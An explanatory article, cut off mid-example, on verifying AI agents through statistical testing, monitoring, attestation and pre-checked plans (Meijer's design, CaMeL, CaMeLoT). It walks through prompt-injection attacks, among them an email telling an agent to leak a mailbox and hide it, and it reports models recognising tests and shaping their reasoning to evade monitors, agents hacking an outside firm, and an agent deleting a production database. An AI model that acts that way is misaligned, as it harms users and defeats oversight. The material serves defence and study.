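# Verifying AI agent behaviour with formal methods, attested hardware and inspectable plans

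## Why agent behaviour is hard to verify, and what can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Agents now write code, manage databases, answer customers and handle email, and some of their actions can't be undone. Verifying an agent means showing that it obeys a stated rule in every case the rule covers, which is roughly the standard engineers aim for in flight software and reactor protection. Agents are far from meeting it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan across a whole task.

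Developers learn most of what they know about an agent by testing it, watching what it does and reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Researchers have been trying to add firmer evidence. Some apply formal methods (mathematical proof or exhaustive search) to the agent's plan or to the software around the model. Others run the agent on hardware that signs a statement of which code it loaded, or have the agent write out its plan before acting, in a form that software or a person can inspect.

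### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a surrounding program, called a framework or harness, to turn some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents are built around the same loop. The framework combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as running a command, the framework carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which is its final answer.

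For example, the owner of an assistant that reads and summarises email might give it three tools, `list_messages`, `read_message` and `send_message`, the last because she sometimes wants it to reply for her. She types "summarise this morning's mail", and the model first requests a `list_messages` call for today. The framework makes the call and adds the four message numbers returned by the mail server to the end of the prompt. The model then requests `read_message` for the first number, and the framework adds that email's text to the prompt. This repeats until the prompt contains all four emails, and the model then writes its summary. The trace, the recorded sequence of actions, is one list and four reads.

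Even this small case shows why agents are hard to verify. The sequence of calls isn't fixed in advance, because the fifth request depends on the text of an email that did not exist when the developer tested the assistant. The model also samples its output, so the same mailbox can produce different calls on different days. The emails go into the same prompt as the owner's request, so a stranger can steer the next call by hiding an instruction in one of them (prompt injection). The loop can also be long; Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

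It helps that the model has no direct access to the mailbox. Every effect on the outside world passes through the framework as a tool call, and ordinary software can examine the call there.

Developers can also limit the model's freedom. In December 2024 Anthropic distinguished agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, from workflows, in which predefined code paths direct them. A workflow for the morning summary would be a fixed graph of steps (list, read each message, summarise, stop) that does not include `send_message`. But the assistant could then no longer do anything for its owner that the graph's author did not foresee.

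### What a clean test supports

Suppose the developer runs the assistant on 1,000 test mailboxes and it never sends an unrequested message. If such failures occur independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.003. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A company that handles 10,000 such requests a day could still see about thirty failures a day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, supporting that target through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

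The arithmetic also assumes that the mailboxes the email assistant will handle in use resemble the test ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates that bound the probability of an agent completing a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. It warns that these certificates hold only under modelling and "transport" assumptions (roughly, that results carry over from the test setting to the setting of use), and that audits do not test these assumptions. For the email assistant, one correspondent who starts planting instructions in messages is enough to break the transport assumption.

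Testing can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound, updated after each output, on the probability that the next one contains a failure substantively different from all those seen so far. It compares its method with the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If five kinds of failure have each occurred once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The paper's bound stays valid even if the tester checks it after every output and uses it to decide whether to stop. This makes it useful for planning tests, but it doesn't show the developer what the unseen failures are.

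Averages also obscure how reliable an agent is. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on twelve measures of reliability, including outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a given task with frequency *p̂* over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p̂* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They kept safety violations out of their overall score because averaging would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% look safer than it is. Their study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so it probably understates the difficulty for an assistant that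 reads strangers' email.

### Models that can recognise a test

All of these statistical methods assume that an agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which is doubtful for current models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation looked like part of a benchmark. It scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest.

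Being able to answer that question when asked is different from raising it unprompted, and both are different from acting on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on that recognition. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers steered the model away from voicing awareness of a test. In some cases, this made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it to do so. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

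*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of the test too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo Research had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at "max". Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks in simulation, the rate of voiced awareness was 9.6%. The methods differ, but the gap suggests that a more natural setting reduces evaluation awareness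 without eliminating it.

Agents under test have also reached real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI afterwards tightened its controls on training and evaluation.

### Watching actions and reading reasoning

Developers can keep observing an agent after release. A monitor, often a second language model, reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), or both. The chain of thought is attractive because it sometimes contains a motive that the actions do not reveal.

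Chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its chain of thought and better able to control what appears there. One experiment in the system card instructed models to reason in a particular form, such as alternating upper and lower case throughout. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

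OpenAI notes that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. The company saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. But there was also a decline in the standard tests, which didn't instruct the model to hide anything. OpenAI attributes that decline mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought.

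Actions are more reliable evidence, up to a point. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor that sees only actions would catch many highly destructive ones. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect this way, because a bad result looks much the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. A trace can show that the email assistant left out the third message, but we can only guess why.

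Writing the rule into the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow it, either. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, as Rabanser and colleagues recount. The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of wording in simulated hacking exercises, and the system card reports the results. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the written scope did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the scope ruled it out more explicitly. A firewall that drops outside connections would work regardless of how the scope was worded.

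### What a checker can get hold of

The firewall and the prompt illustrate the difference between checked and inferred behaviour. Inferring behaviour means generalising from a sample of past behaviour to cases nobody has seen. A check tests whether a definite object satisfies a definite rule, so it needs an object that can be inspected in full. An agent provides several such objects.

| Object | In the email assistant | What a check could establish |
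|---|---|---|
| Plan | List today's messages, read each, write a summary | No branch of this plan sends mail |
| Workflow | A fixed graph that runs every morning | No path reaches "send" without passing "owner approves" |
| Framework | The program that reads the model's output and runs the tools | It runs no tool outside the list the owner granted |
| Tool call | `send_message` with a given recipient and text | This call obeys the policy on recipients |
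| Code and machine | The framework and its mail filter on a rented server | The server loaded the version the owner approved |

These do not include the model's intentions, if it has any, or its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. A server can prove which file of weights it loaded, but this identifies the model without making its behaviour any more certain.

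Some properties of an agent can be proved without predicting what the model will output. A proof that the framework runs no tool outside the granted list holds for any output, including hostile output, because it treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. However, such guarantees tend to concern what the agent cannot do, and rarely cover whether it did the job well.

Dantas and colleagues sort the work by whether checking happens before, during or after execution. A plan can be checked before the agent can do any harm, but the check has to allow for data the agent has not yet read, and it is worth little if the agent can depart from the plan afterwards. A runtime monitor tests each call against a policy as the agent makes it, so it has access to the actual arguments but only to the execution up to that point. Checking the finished trace covers the whole execution, but only after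 any harm is done.

### The vocabulary of formal verification

The simplest rules apply to single steps. A precondition must be true before a step runs, and a postcondition must be true after it. For `send_message`, the precondition might be that the owner has approved the text, and the postcondition might be that exactly one message has gone to the person she named. One step's postcondition can satisfy the next step's precondition. For example, `list_messages` guarantees valid message numbers, which `read_message` requires.

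Other rules concern whole sequences, and computer scientists divide them into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the assistant never sends mail without approval. If the assistant breaks it, the trace contains the step where it did so. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every urgent message appears in a summary. An unfinished trace cannot show that this rule has been broken, because the summary might still come. If a plan has an end, however, a checker can read to the last step and see whether the summary is there.

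Dantas and colleagues work with plans of this finite kind. They write a plan as π = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), a sequence of actions, and a rule as φ, and the question for a verifier is whether π ⊨ φ, that is, whether the plan satisfies the rule. (They call any such φ a safety property, which is looser than the usage above.) For φ they use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. In one common version the approval rule is

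¬send **W** approve

where **W** means "unless and until": no sending happens unless and until approval does. Read strictly, this lets a single approval license every message afterwards. An owner who wanted a fresh approval each time needs a longer formula, and no checker will tell her that she wrote the wrong one.

One way to test a system against a rule is model checking, an automatic search of every reachable state of a finite model. A crude model of the email assistant might track only whether it has read the mail, whether the owner has approved a reply and whether the reply has gone out. Three yes-or-no facts allow at most eight states, and the checker visits each one it can reach. It then either reports that the reply never goes out unapproved or prints the steps that lead to an unapproved reply. Those steps are often a model checker's most useful output. SPIN and NuSMV are long-established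 model checkers. The number of possible states doubles with every yes-or-no fact added, so thirty facts allow more than a billion. Engineers keep the model small by leaving out details, so the result holds for the model but not necessarily for the real system.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument that a computer verifies step by step. The argument can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, it can show that the summarising loop reads each message once and then stops, however long the inbox is. Tools such as Coq and Dafny usually need more human work than a model checker, because someone has to find the facts that stay true on every pass through the loop.

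Constraint solving checks a rule by searching for a counterexample. The engineer writes formulas that describe what the code permits and what would violate the policy, and a program called a solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check that the assistant can only write to colleagues, the solver searches for an address outside the company that the code accepts. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific bug to fix. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every address. The solver may also run out of time without establishing whether the rule holds.

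### Which code ran, and on what

Proofs of this kind apply to a program as written. When the assistant runs on a rented server, the assistant's owner cannot directly see whether the program handling her mail is the verified one or an altered copy. Trusted hardware addresses this gap, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) briefly explains the terms.

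A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the software that runs virtual machines. If the assistant runs inside one, the cloud company that owns the server is not supposed to be able to read the mail. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the TEE loaded at the start, so changing one line of the mail filter changes the measurement. Remote attestation is a report of that measurement, signed with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer, which lets someone elsewhere check what the TEE loaded. The owner's laptop could request this report and compare the measurement with that of the version she approved before sending the mailbox password.

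Bicakci's design lets an outside auditor confirm that a funding agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application. He cautions that this alone does not show whether the resulting score was good. Similarly, a mail filter with a bug can still pass attestation.

### What has to be trusted

Every guarantee of this kind holds only if certain things it does not check work correctly. Security engineers call these things the trusted computing base. For a model-checked workflow, they include the model checker, the translation of the workflow into the checker's language, and the framework that is supposed to follow the graph. For attestation, they include the processor, the manufacturer's keys, and whoever keeps the list of approved fingerprints.

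The boundary is easy to draw in the wrong place. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits, so a proof about the sandbox would not cover them. The language model belongs outside the boundary wherever possible. If a guarantee depends on the model behaving well, only testing and observation can support that assumption, and they have the weaknesses described above.

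For any system that claims to make an agent verifiable, we should therefore ask what it checks, which rule it checks against, and what we have to trust for the result to be valid.

Suppose a vendor offers the email assistant on attested hardware, with a filter that stops mail to outside addresses. Attestation checks the code's fingerprint at launch against an approved one, and the filter checks the recipient of each outgoing message against a list of permitted domains. The owner has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, the code that extracts the address from the model's request, and the vendor's word that no other tool can send data out. Even if all of that trust is justified, the assistant could give her a summary that gets the third email completely wrong.

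## Verifying an email agent's plan before it runs

If an agent must submit its whole plan before acting, a checker can inspect the plan first. *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), by the programming-language designer Erik Meijer, proposes building agents this way. The model writes out every step in a restricted format, a checker tests the steps against a written policy, and a separate program runs them only if they pass. Meijer calls this list of steps a workflow, but we call it a plan because the model writes a new one for each request.

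### An email that contains instructions

Meijer's example closely resembles the morning-summary assistant. Michelle, whose company uses the domain valleysharks.com, has an agent with two tools, `fetch_mail` and `send_email`. She asks it to fetch and summarise her emails. One email claims that legal compliance requires an external backup of the mailbox. It tells the agent to send a summary to an address at another company without asking for confirmation, and not to tell Michelle about this email or the summary it sent.

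In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads that email along with the rest, and its next output is a `send_email` call containing a summary of Michelle's four real messages, among them a seed-round invitation and a discussion of a Series A investment. Only then does it write her summary, which lists the same four messages and nothing else. She has no way of knowing that a stranger has already read it. (Meijer invites readers to try this on a model themselves, but he gives no figures for how often it works.)

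Prompt injection of this kind works because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. SQL injection exploited a similar weakness in databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a command that deletes the table of users. Programmers stopped this attack by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value. Meijer wants the same separation between instructions and data for agents.

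### Fixing the plan before the mail arrives

In his design, the model sees Michelle's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of her emails. It returns a plan in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each step names a tool, its arguments, a label for the result and the step that follows. Stripped of the JSON punctuation, the plan is:

```
emails_fetched = fetch_mail()
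email_summary  = summarize_emails(emails_fetched)
return email_summary
```

When the model writes this plan, `emails_fetched` is only a name for a value that does not exist yet. A simple interpreter later runs the steps and fills in the values. The sequence of tools is fixed before the attacker's text arrives. Because the plan has no `send_email` step, no email can add one.

The attacker's text still reaches a language model, because `summarize_emails` calls one. But that call has no tools and can only return text. Meijer prompts the model to mark suspicious messages, and in his sample output the attacker's email appears in Michelle's list with a warning. That warning depends on the model working as intended. A cleverer injection might cause the summariser to drop a message or invent one, and Meijer falls back on conventional guardrails against this.

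### When the attack comes before the plan

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect against instructions that are already in the prompt when the model writes the plan. In one of Meijer's two examples, the supplier of the `fetch_mail` tool hides an instruction in the tool's description, telling the model to send summaries to an outside address whenever it fetches mail. In the other, a malicious user adds a similar instruction to an innocent-looking request. In both cases the model may write a plan that leaks the mailbox.

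| Where the instruction is | In the prompt when the model plans? | What stops the leak |
|---|---|---|
| An email in the mailbox | No | The plan is already fixed |
| The description of a tool | Yes | The checker rejects the plan |
| The user's request | Yes | The checker rejects the plan |

To reject such a plan, the checker needs a rule about where data may go. Meijer's rule has a source, the result of fetching mail, and a sink, the body of an outgoing email. No data may flow from the source to the sink if the recipient's address is outside valleysharks.com. A checker can enforce this by tracking taint, a mark that it puts on data from the source and passes on to everything computed from that data:

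```
emails  = fetch_mail()                    marked
summary = summarize(emails)               marked, computed from emails
send_email(to: outsider, body: summary)   violation
return summary
```

The checker reads the plan without running any of it, so it finds the violation before any email is sent. Meijer suggests using existing code-analysis tools such as CodeQL, which searches programs for paths of this kind. Invariant Labs (2024) had already written a similar rule for an agent that reads Google documents and posts to Slack, though its software applies the rule while the agent is running.

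A plain list of permitted recipients would also have stopped the leak. This comparison comes from clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*; clauz3 is an experimental checker for Python programs written by agents. The list is cruder because it would stop Michelle from having the agent send any message to a client, even one she dictated herself, which the data-flow rule allows. It also cannot stop the agent from sending mailbox contents to a permitted address that should not receive them.

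Taint tracking can block harmless messages. If Michelle wanted to tell a client how many emails had arrived that day, the checker would block the message because the number comes from the mailbox. *Background And Related Work* from clauz3 describes an open-source implementation of Meijer's design that supports sanitisers, which are steps whose output the checker treats as clean. Each sanitiser makes the agent more useful but adds code that the owner has to trust.

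The rule also covers only the tools its author named. In Meijer's article, the harmless plan calls a tool named `fetch_mail`, while the rule refers to `fetch_email`. The mismatch doesn't matter in an illustration, but in a working system, a checker that matched names literally would find no source in a plan that used `fetch_mail`, and would approve the plan even if it leaked data.

### Deleting two files

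Data-flow rules cover leaks, but a plan can also do more than its user asked. Meijer's second example is a request to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, with a tool that accepts patterns. The model might call `delete_file("*.txt")`, which is shorter than two calls but deletes every text file in the folder. The step's description still reads as though it deletes only `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, so a person who skimmed the descriptions could easily approve it.

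A checker needs postconditions to catch this. Write *F* for the set of files that exist before an action and *F*′ for the set that exist after it. The obvious postcondition for the tool is that every file matching the pattern is gone:

`delete_file(p)`: for every file *f*, if *f* matches *p*, then *f* ∉ *F*′

The obvious postcondition for the whole plan is that the two named files are gone:

`delete_files()`: foo.txt ∉ *F*′ and bar.txt ∉ *F*′

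By these rules, `delete_file("*.txt")` is correct. Both files match the pattern, so both are gone, and neither rule mentions any other file. The missing part is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool:

`delete_file(p)`: for every file *f*, if *f* does not match *p*, then *f* ∈ *F*′ exactly when *f* ∈ *F*

He writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails verification, but it needs one more rule. The new condition only describes what the tool leaves alone, and `delete_file("*.txt")` still removes both named files, which is all the plan's postcondition requires. The plan needs a frame condition too:

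`delete_files()`: for every file *f* other than foo.txt and bar.txt, *f* ∈ *F*′ exactly when *f* ∈ *F*

Suppose the folder also contains `notes.txt`. The tool's first postcondition implies that `notes.txt` is gone, but the plan's frame condition requires it to remain, so the checker finds a counterexample and rejects the plan. The checker also needs the tool's own frame condition to approve the right plan, which deletes `foo.txt` and then `bar.txt`. Without that condition, the checker could not rule out that the second call also removes `notes.txt` or restores `foo.txt`.

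John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. It is hard to solve completely because an action can change so many things. In *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act*, a talk at an engineering conference, Meijer (2026) recounts losing a file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His slide shows that a Perl command had blanked it. Blanking a file leaves it in place, so every condition above would still hold. A rule to prevent the loss would also have to mention the files' contents.

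The clauz3 checker instead works out a complete list of the effects that a program can have on the outside world and assumes that nothing else happens. A rule such as "delete only these two files" then covers everything else without a separate frame condition, at least for the kinds of effect that the checker tracks.

### Hard to produce, cheap to check

Meijer credits the underlying idea to work from the 1990s on proof-carrying code. Operating systems at the time let applications install packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Filters ran fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty or hostile filter could corrupt everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel publish a safety policy and the filter's author supply a formal proof that the filter obeyed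 it. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the programmer and the recipient each compute a logical formula from the program and the policy. If the formula is provable, the program is guaranteed to be safe. The programmer has to find a proof, perhaps with intensive analysis or human help. The recipient only has to check that each step of the proof follows from the rules, and a simple version of the checker takes a couple of pages of code. The recipient doesn't need to trust the programmer. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

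Java made a related idea routine. Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for a "virtual machine" that runs on many kinds of computer, and a browser might download it from a stranger. Before the bytecode runs, a verifier confirms, for example, that no instruction treats an ordinary number as a reference to an object. The virtual machine can then skip those checks while the program runs (Coglio, 2002). *Java bytecode verification* (Leroy, 2003) presents the various verification algorithms as forms of dataflow analysis, which also includes taint tracking. In a lighter version of verification, the bytecode comes with notes on the types of its values, and the verifier only has to confirm them. *Computing stack maps with interfaces* (Besson, Jensen and Turpin, 2008) aims to improve this version. Microsoft's .NET, the other precedent Meijer cites, also verifies code before running it.

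In another talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) compares finding and checking proofs to Sudoku. Filling in the grid can be hard, but anyone can check a finished one. He wants the model to write the proofs, since it can produce them easily and an invalid one will fail the check.

The email example in his 2025 article works differently, though. The article opens by requiring the agent to generate a proof, but the model in the example supplies only a plan, and a tool such as CodeQL has to work out the data flow. This takes little computation for a plan of three or four steps, but the owner has to trust a large analysis program instead of a proof checker a couple of pages long. The same is true of clauz3, which currently proves each program afresh with Z3, a widely used constraint solver.

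The policies also differ. Type safety means the same thing for every Java program, so the designers of the virtual machine could define it once. A rule about who may receive Michelle's mail is specific to one company, and somebody there has to write it and keep it up to date. However, agent plans are short. Necula doubted that his method of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, but scale is less of a worry for a plan with four tool calls.

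### Business rules and a one-dollar car

Much of *Return of the Theorem* is about how to write such rules. Meijer starts from an incident in which someone persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a car for $1. In his version, the model cannot simply agree to the sale. It has to answer with a program in Universalis, a language that reads like English but consists of Horn clauses, logical rules of the form "this is true if all of these are true". The dealer writes its business rules in the same language. One might be:

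permitted(*model*, *price*) if floor(*model*, *f*) and *price* ≥ *f*

Each set of rules defines a table. The dealer's table contains every permitted combination of model and price, and the program's table contains every sale the program would make. The program is safe if every row in its table also appears in the dealer's table. Meijer uses a constraint solver to look for a row that is missing from the dealer's table. If the floor price were $40,000, the solver would find the sale at $1, and the program would never run. The same method can check for leaks, by looking for a path from private data to the outside world, and check permissions, by looking for a user who can do something without being authorised to.

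If the checker rejects a plan, the model writes another. Meijer would reject any plan that nobody can prove safe. He argues that courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. For agents, he considers wrongful approval the worse mistake, because running a harmful plan may be irreversible, while rejecting a harmless one wastes a little computing time.

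This makes a good policy more important, because a model that keeps writing plans until one passes is in effect searching for any plan the policy fails to exclude. `delete_file("*.txt")` is an example of what such a search can find. Meijer's design also translates the user's request into a formal specification automatically. If the translation is wrong, the checker will approve a plan that meets the specification but doesn't do what the user asked.

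A proof also doesn't show whether someone has manipulated the agent. In clauz3, the agent proposes its own contract, a list of limits on what its program will do, and the user decides whether to accept it. clauz3's *FAQ* acknowledges that a manipulated agent can still propose a weak contract. The user can see this weakness before approving anything, but that helps only if the user reads the contract. In Meijer's design, the operator sets the policy, so a manipulated agent cannot weaken it.

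### When the next step depends on the last result

The most serious objection to fixing a plan in advance is that agents are useful largely because they react to new information. If Michelle asks her agent to do whatever her colleague Anna requests in this morning's email, nobody can write the plan before reading that email.

Meijer's conference talk gives a partial answer. The plan is a program in which each tool call comes with a continuation, a function that takes the tool's result and returns the rest of the plan. The written version includes a small example in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The example plan reads a file and reports how many characters it contains, and the policy forbids deletion. To prove the plan safe, the model has to show that no deletion follows for any text the file might contain. The plan language includes a delete operation, so a model can propose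 a plan that uses it, but that plan cannot be proved safe.

A plan can therefore branch on data that nobody has seen yet, provided that every branch is safe. For example, Michelle's agent could accept a meeting invitation if her calendar is free and decline it otherwise. A language model could even choose between the branches at run time. A hostile invitation might cause the model to choose wrongly, but could not add a third option. However, the checker has to consider every branch in advance.

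None of this helps with Anna's email, because the agent would have to read it before writing a second plan. The checker could verify that plan too, but the email would already be in the prompt, so the protection that came from planning before the data arrived would be gone. The policy is then the only protection left, and the checker also has to keep track of which private data the first plan fetched. Coding agents work this way much of the time, since they run a test, read the error and decide what to try next. clauz3's developers list it as an open question whether planning before seeing the data suits coding agents at all.

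Some rules also depend on values that aren't known until the plan runs. If Michelle asks the agent to forward a summary to whoever sent the latest email, the plan contains only a placeholder for the recipient's address, so the checker cannot tell whether that person works at her company. Meijer accepts that some checks have to wait until run time, and points out that Java also checks array positions while a program runs, even though the verifier has already passed it. Necula let programmers insert run-time checks to make their code easier to prove safe. Michelle's plan could similarly include a step that stops it unless the address is internal, which would allow the checker to approve it.

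Checking the plan first is useful even if the owner also needs a runtime monitor. A monitor could have blocked the message to the outsider too, but when a plan has several irreversible steps, it may refuse the second after the agent has already carried out the first. The clauz3 developers make this argument for static proof, and they expect the strongest systems to use both proof and monitoring.

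Meijer's article contains no experiment, so it does not measure how many attacks the checker stops or how many harmless plans it rejects. Meijer says that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects the quality of an agent's answers. He expects it to help, because a model that has to "think in code" may reason more carefully. The plan's language might also matter. Meijer dismisses Python, the language many models write best, because importing a Python module runs code that can change even what addition does. Even so, clauz3 checks Python programs.

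## Model checking an agent's Python plan with CaMeLoT

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind published in 2025, has a language model write its plan in a restricted form of Python. Like Meijer's design, it fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data, but unlike his, it checks the plan only while running it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the plan runs. Its software turns the Python into a small finite model, and a model checker searches that model for any path that breaks a rule.

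### Two models and an interpreter

Suppose an employee asks her agent to find Bob's email address in the company's general chat channel and tell him about a meeting. CaMeL gives this request to a privileged model, which knows what tools exist but never sees the chat messages. The privileged model writes a plan:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}",
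                              EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line calls a quarantined model. Like the summariser in Meijer's plan, it reads the untrusted messages but has no tools. It must answer in a fixed format, here an email address. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023.

A hostile chat message cannot add a step to the plan, but it can corrupt the data the plan uses. If an attacker posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it, and the plan will send the message to the attacker while following the steps the employee wanted. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter, the program that runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the tool, its arguments and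 their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. One policy denies a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source.

A CaMeL policy checks one call at a time, which makes some rules awkward to write. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. An agent that does neither breaks this rule without making any forbidden call.

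Like any runtime monitor, CaMeL can also catch a problem late. In another of the paper's examples, an agent investigates an alert at length and then disconnects the affected computer from the network, which requires approval. If the plan contains no approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the call to disconnect the computer, after the owner has paid for the whole investigation.

### From Python to a finite-state machine

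CaMeLoT first parses the plan into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its assignments, calls, branches and loops. It then divides the tree into four types of region: tool calls, computations that involve no tool, conditionals and loops. A tool call nested inside another expression becomes a separate region that comes before the rest of the expression. CaMeLoT also looks up each tool's argument names, so it extracts the same facts whether the model wrote `send_direct_message(email, body)` or named each argument.

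Ordinary code does all of this. An earlier system by Ramani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate plans into a form a model checker could read, so a translation error could have invalidated the result. CaMeLoT's owner has to trust the extraction code instead.

The regions become a finite-state machine *M* = (*S*, *s*₀, Δ, Σ, *L*). *S* is the set of states, which correspond to points in the program, and *s*₀ is the initial state. Δ contains the possible transitions between states, and Σ contains the changes each transition makes to the model's variables. *L* gives what is true in each state, such as "the plan is calling `send_direct_message`".

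CaMeLoT does not evaluate conditions. At an `if` statement, the model can take either branch, and after each round of a loop, it can start another round or leave. This keeps the model finite however many messages the channel contains.

Each variable also has one of four labels for its origin, in increasing order of suspicion:

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

The plan's values are tracked using four taint levels instead of a single mark. Fixed text in the plan is trusted, parameters from the user's query are labelled "user", output from outside tools is untrusted, and the quarantined model's output is labelled "qllm". A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels.

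The plan for Bob has no branches, so its machine is a single chain:

| State | Step | What CaMeLoT records |
|---|---|---|
| *s*_INIT | None yet | Nothing called |
| *s*₀ | Read the channel | `messages` is untrusted |
| *s*₁ | Extract the address | `email` has the label qllm, so it is tainted |
| *s*₂ | Send the message | The recipient is `email`, so the recipient is tainted |
| *s*_DONE | Finished | No further calls |

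The text "Meeting at 3pm" remains trusted, because the privileged model wrote it into the plan.

### Rules about every possible path

CaMeLoT's rules are formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic for systems that can develop in more than one way. Each operator combines a letter for paths (**A** for all paths, **E** for at least one) with a letter for time (**G** for always, **F** for eventually, **X** for the next state, **U** for until). CaMeLoT uses the model checker nuXmv, which extends NuSMV, and the definitions below follow the *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues, 2019).

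| Formula | True in a state if |
|---|---|
| **AG** *p* | *p* is true now and in every later state on every path |
| **AF** *p* | every path reaches a state where *p* is true |
| **EF** *p* | at least one path reaches a state where *p* is true |
| **AX** *p* | *p* is true in every possible next state |
| **A**[*p* **U** *q*] | every path reaches a state where *q* is true, and *p* is true in every state before it |

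These operators describe only the current state and later ones. For rules about the past, such as "someone has already confirmed this", CaMeLoT adds variables that become true when the plan calls a tool and stay true afterwards.

The rule for the chat example is

**AG**(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

In other words, whenever the plan sends a direct message, the recipient's address must be trusted. CaMeLoT gives nuXmv the machine and the formula, and nuXmv finds that the formula fails at *s*₂. Its counterexample is a path from the start to the violation, which amounts to this:

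```
start    read_channel_messages_called = FALSE
...
later    send_direct_message_called   = TRUE
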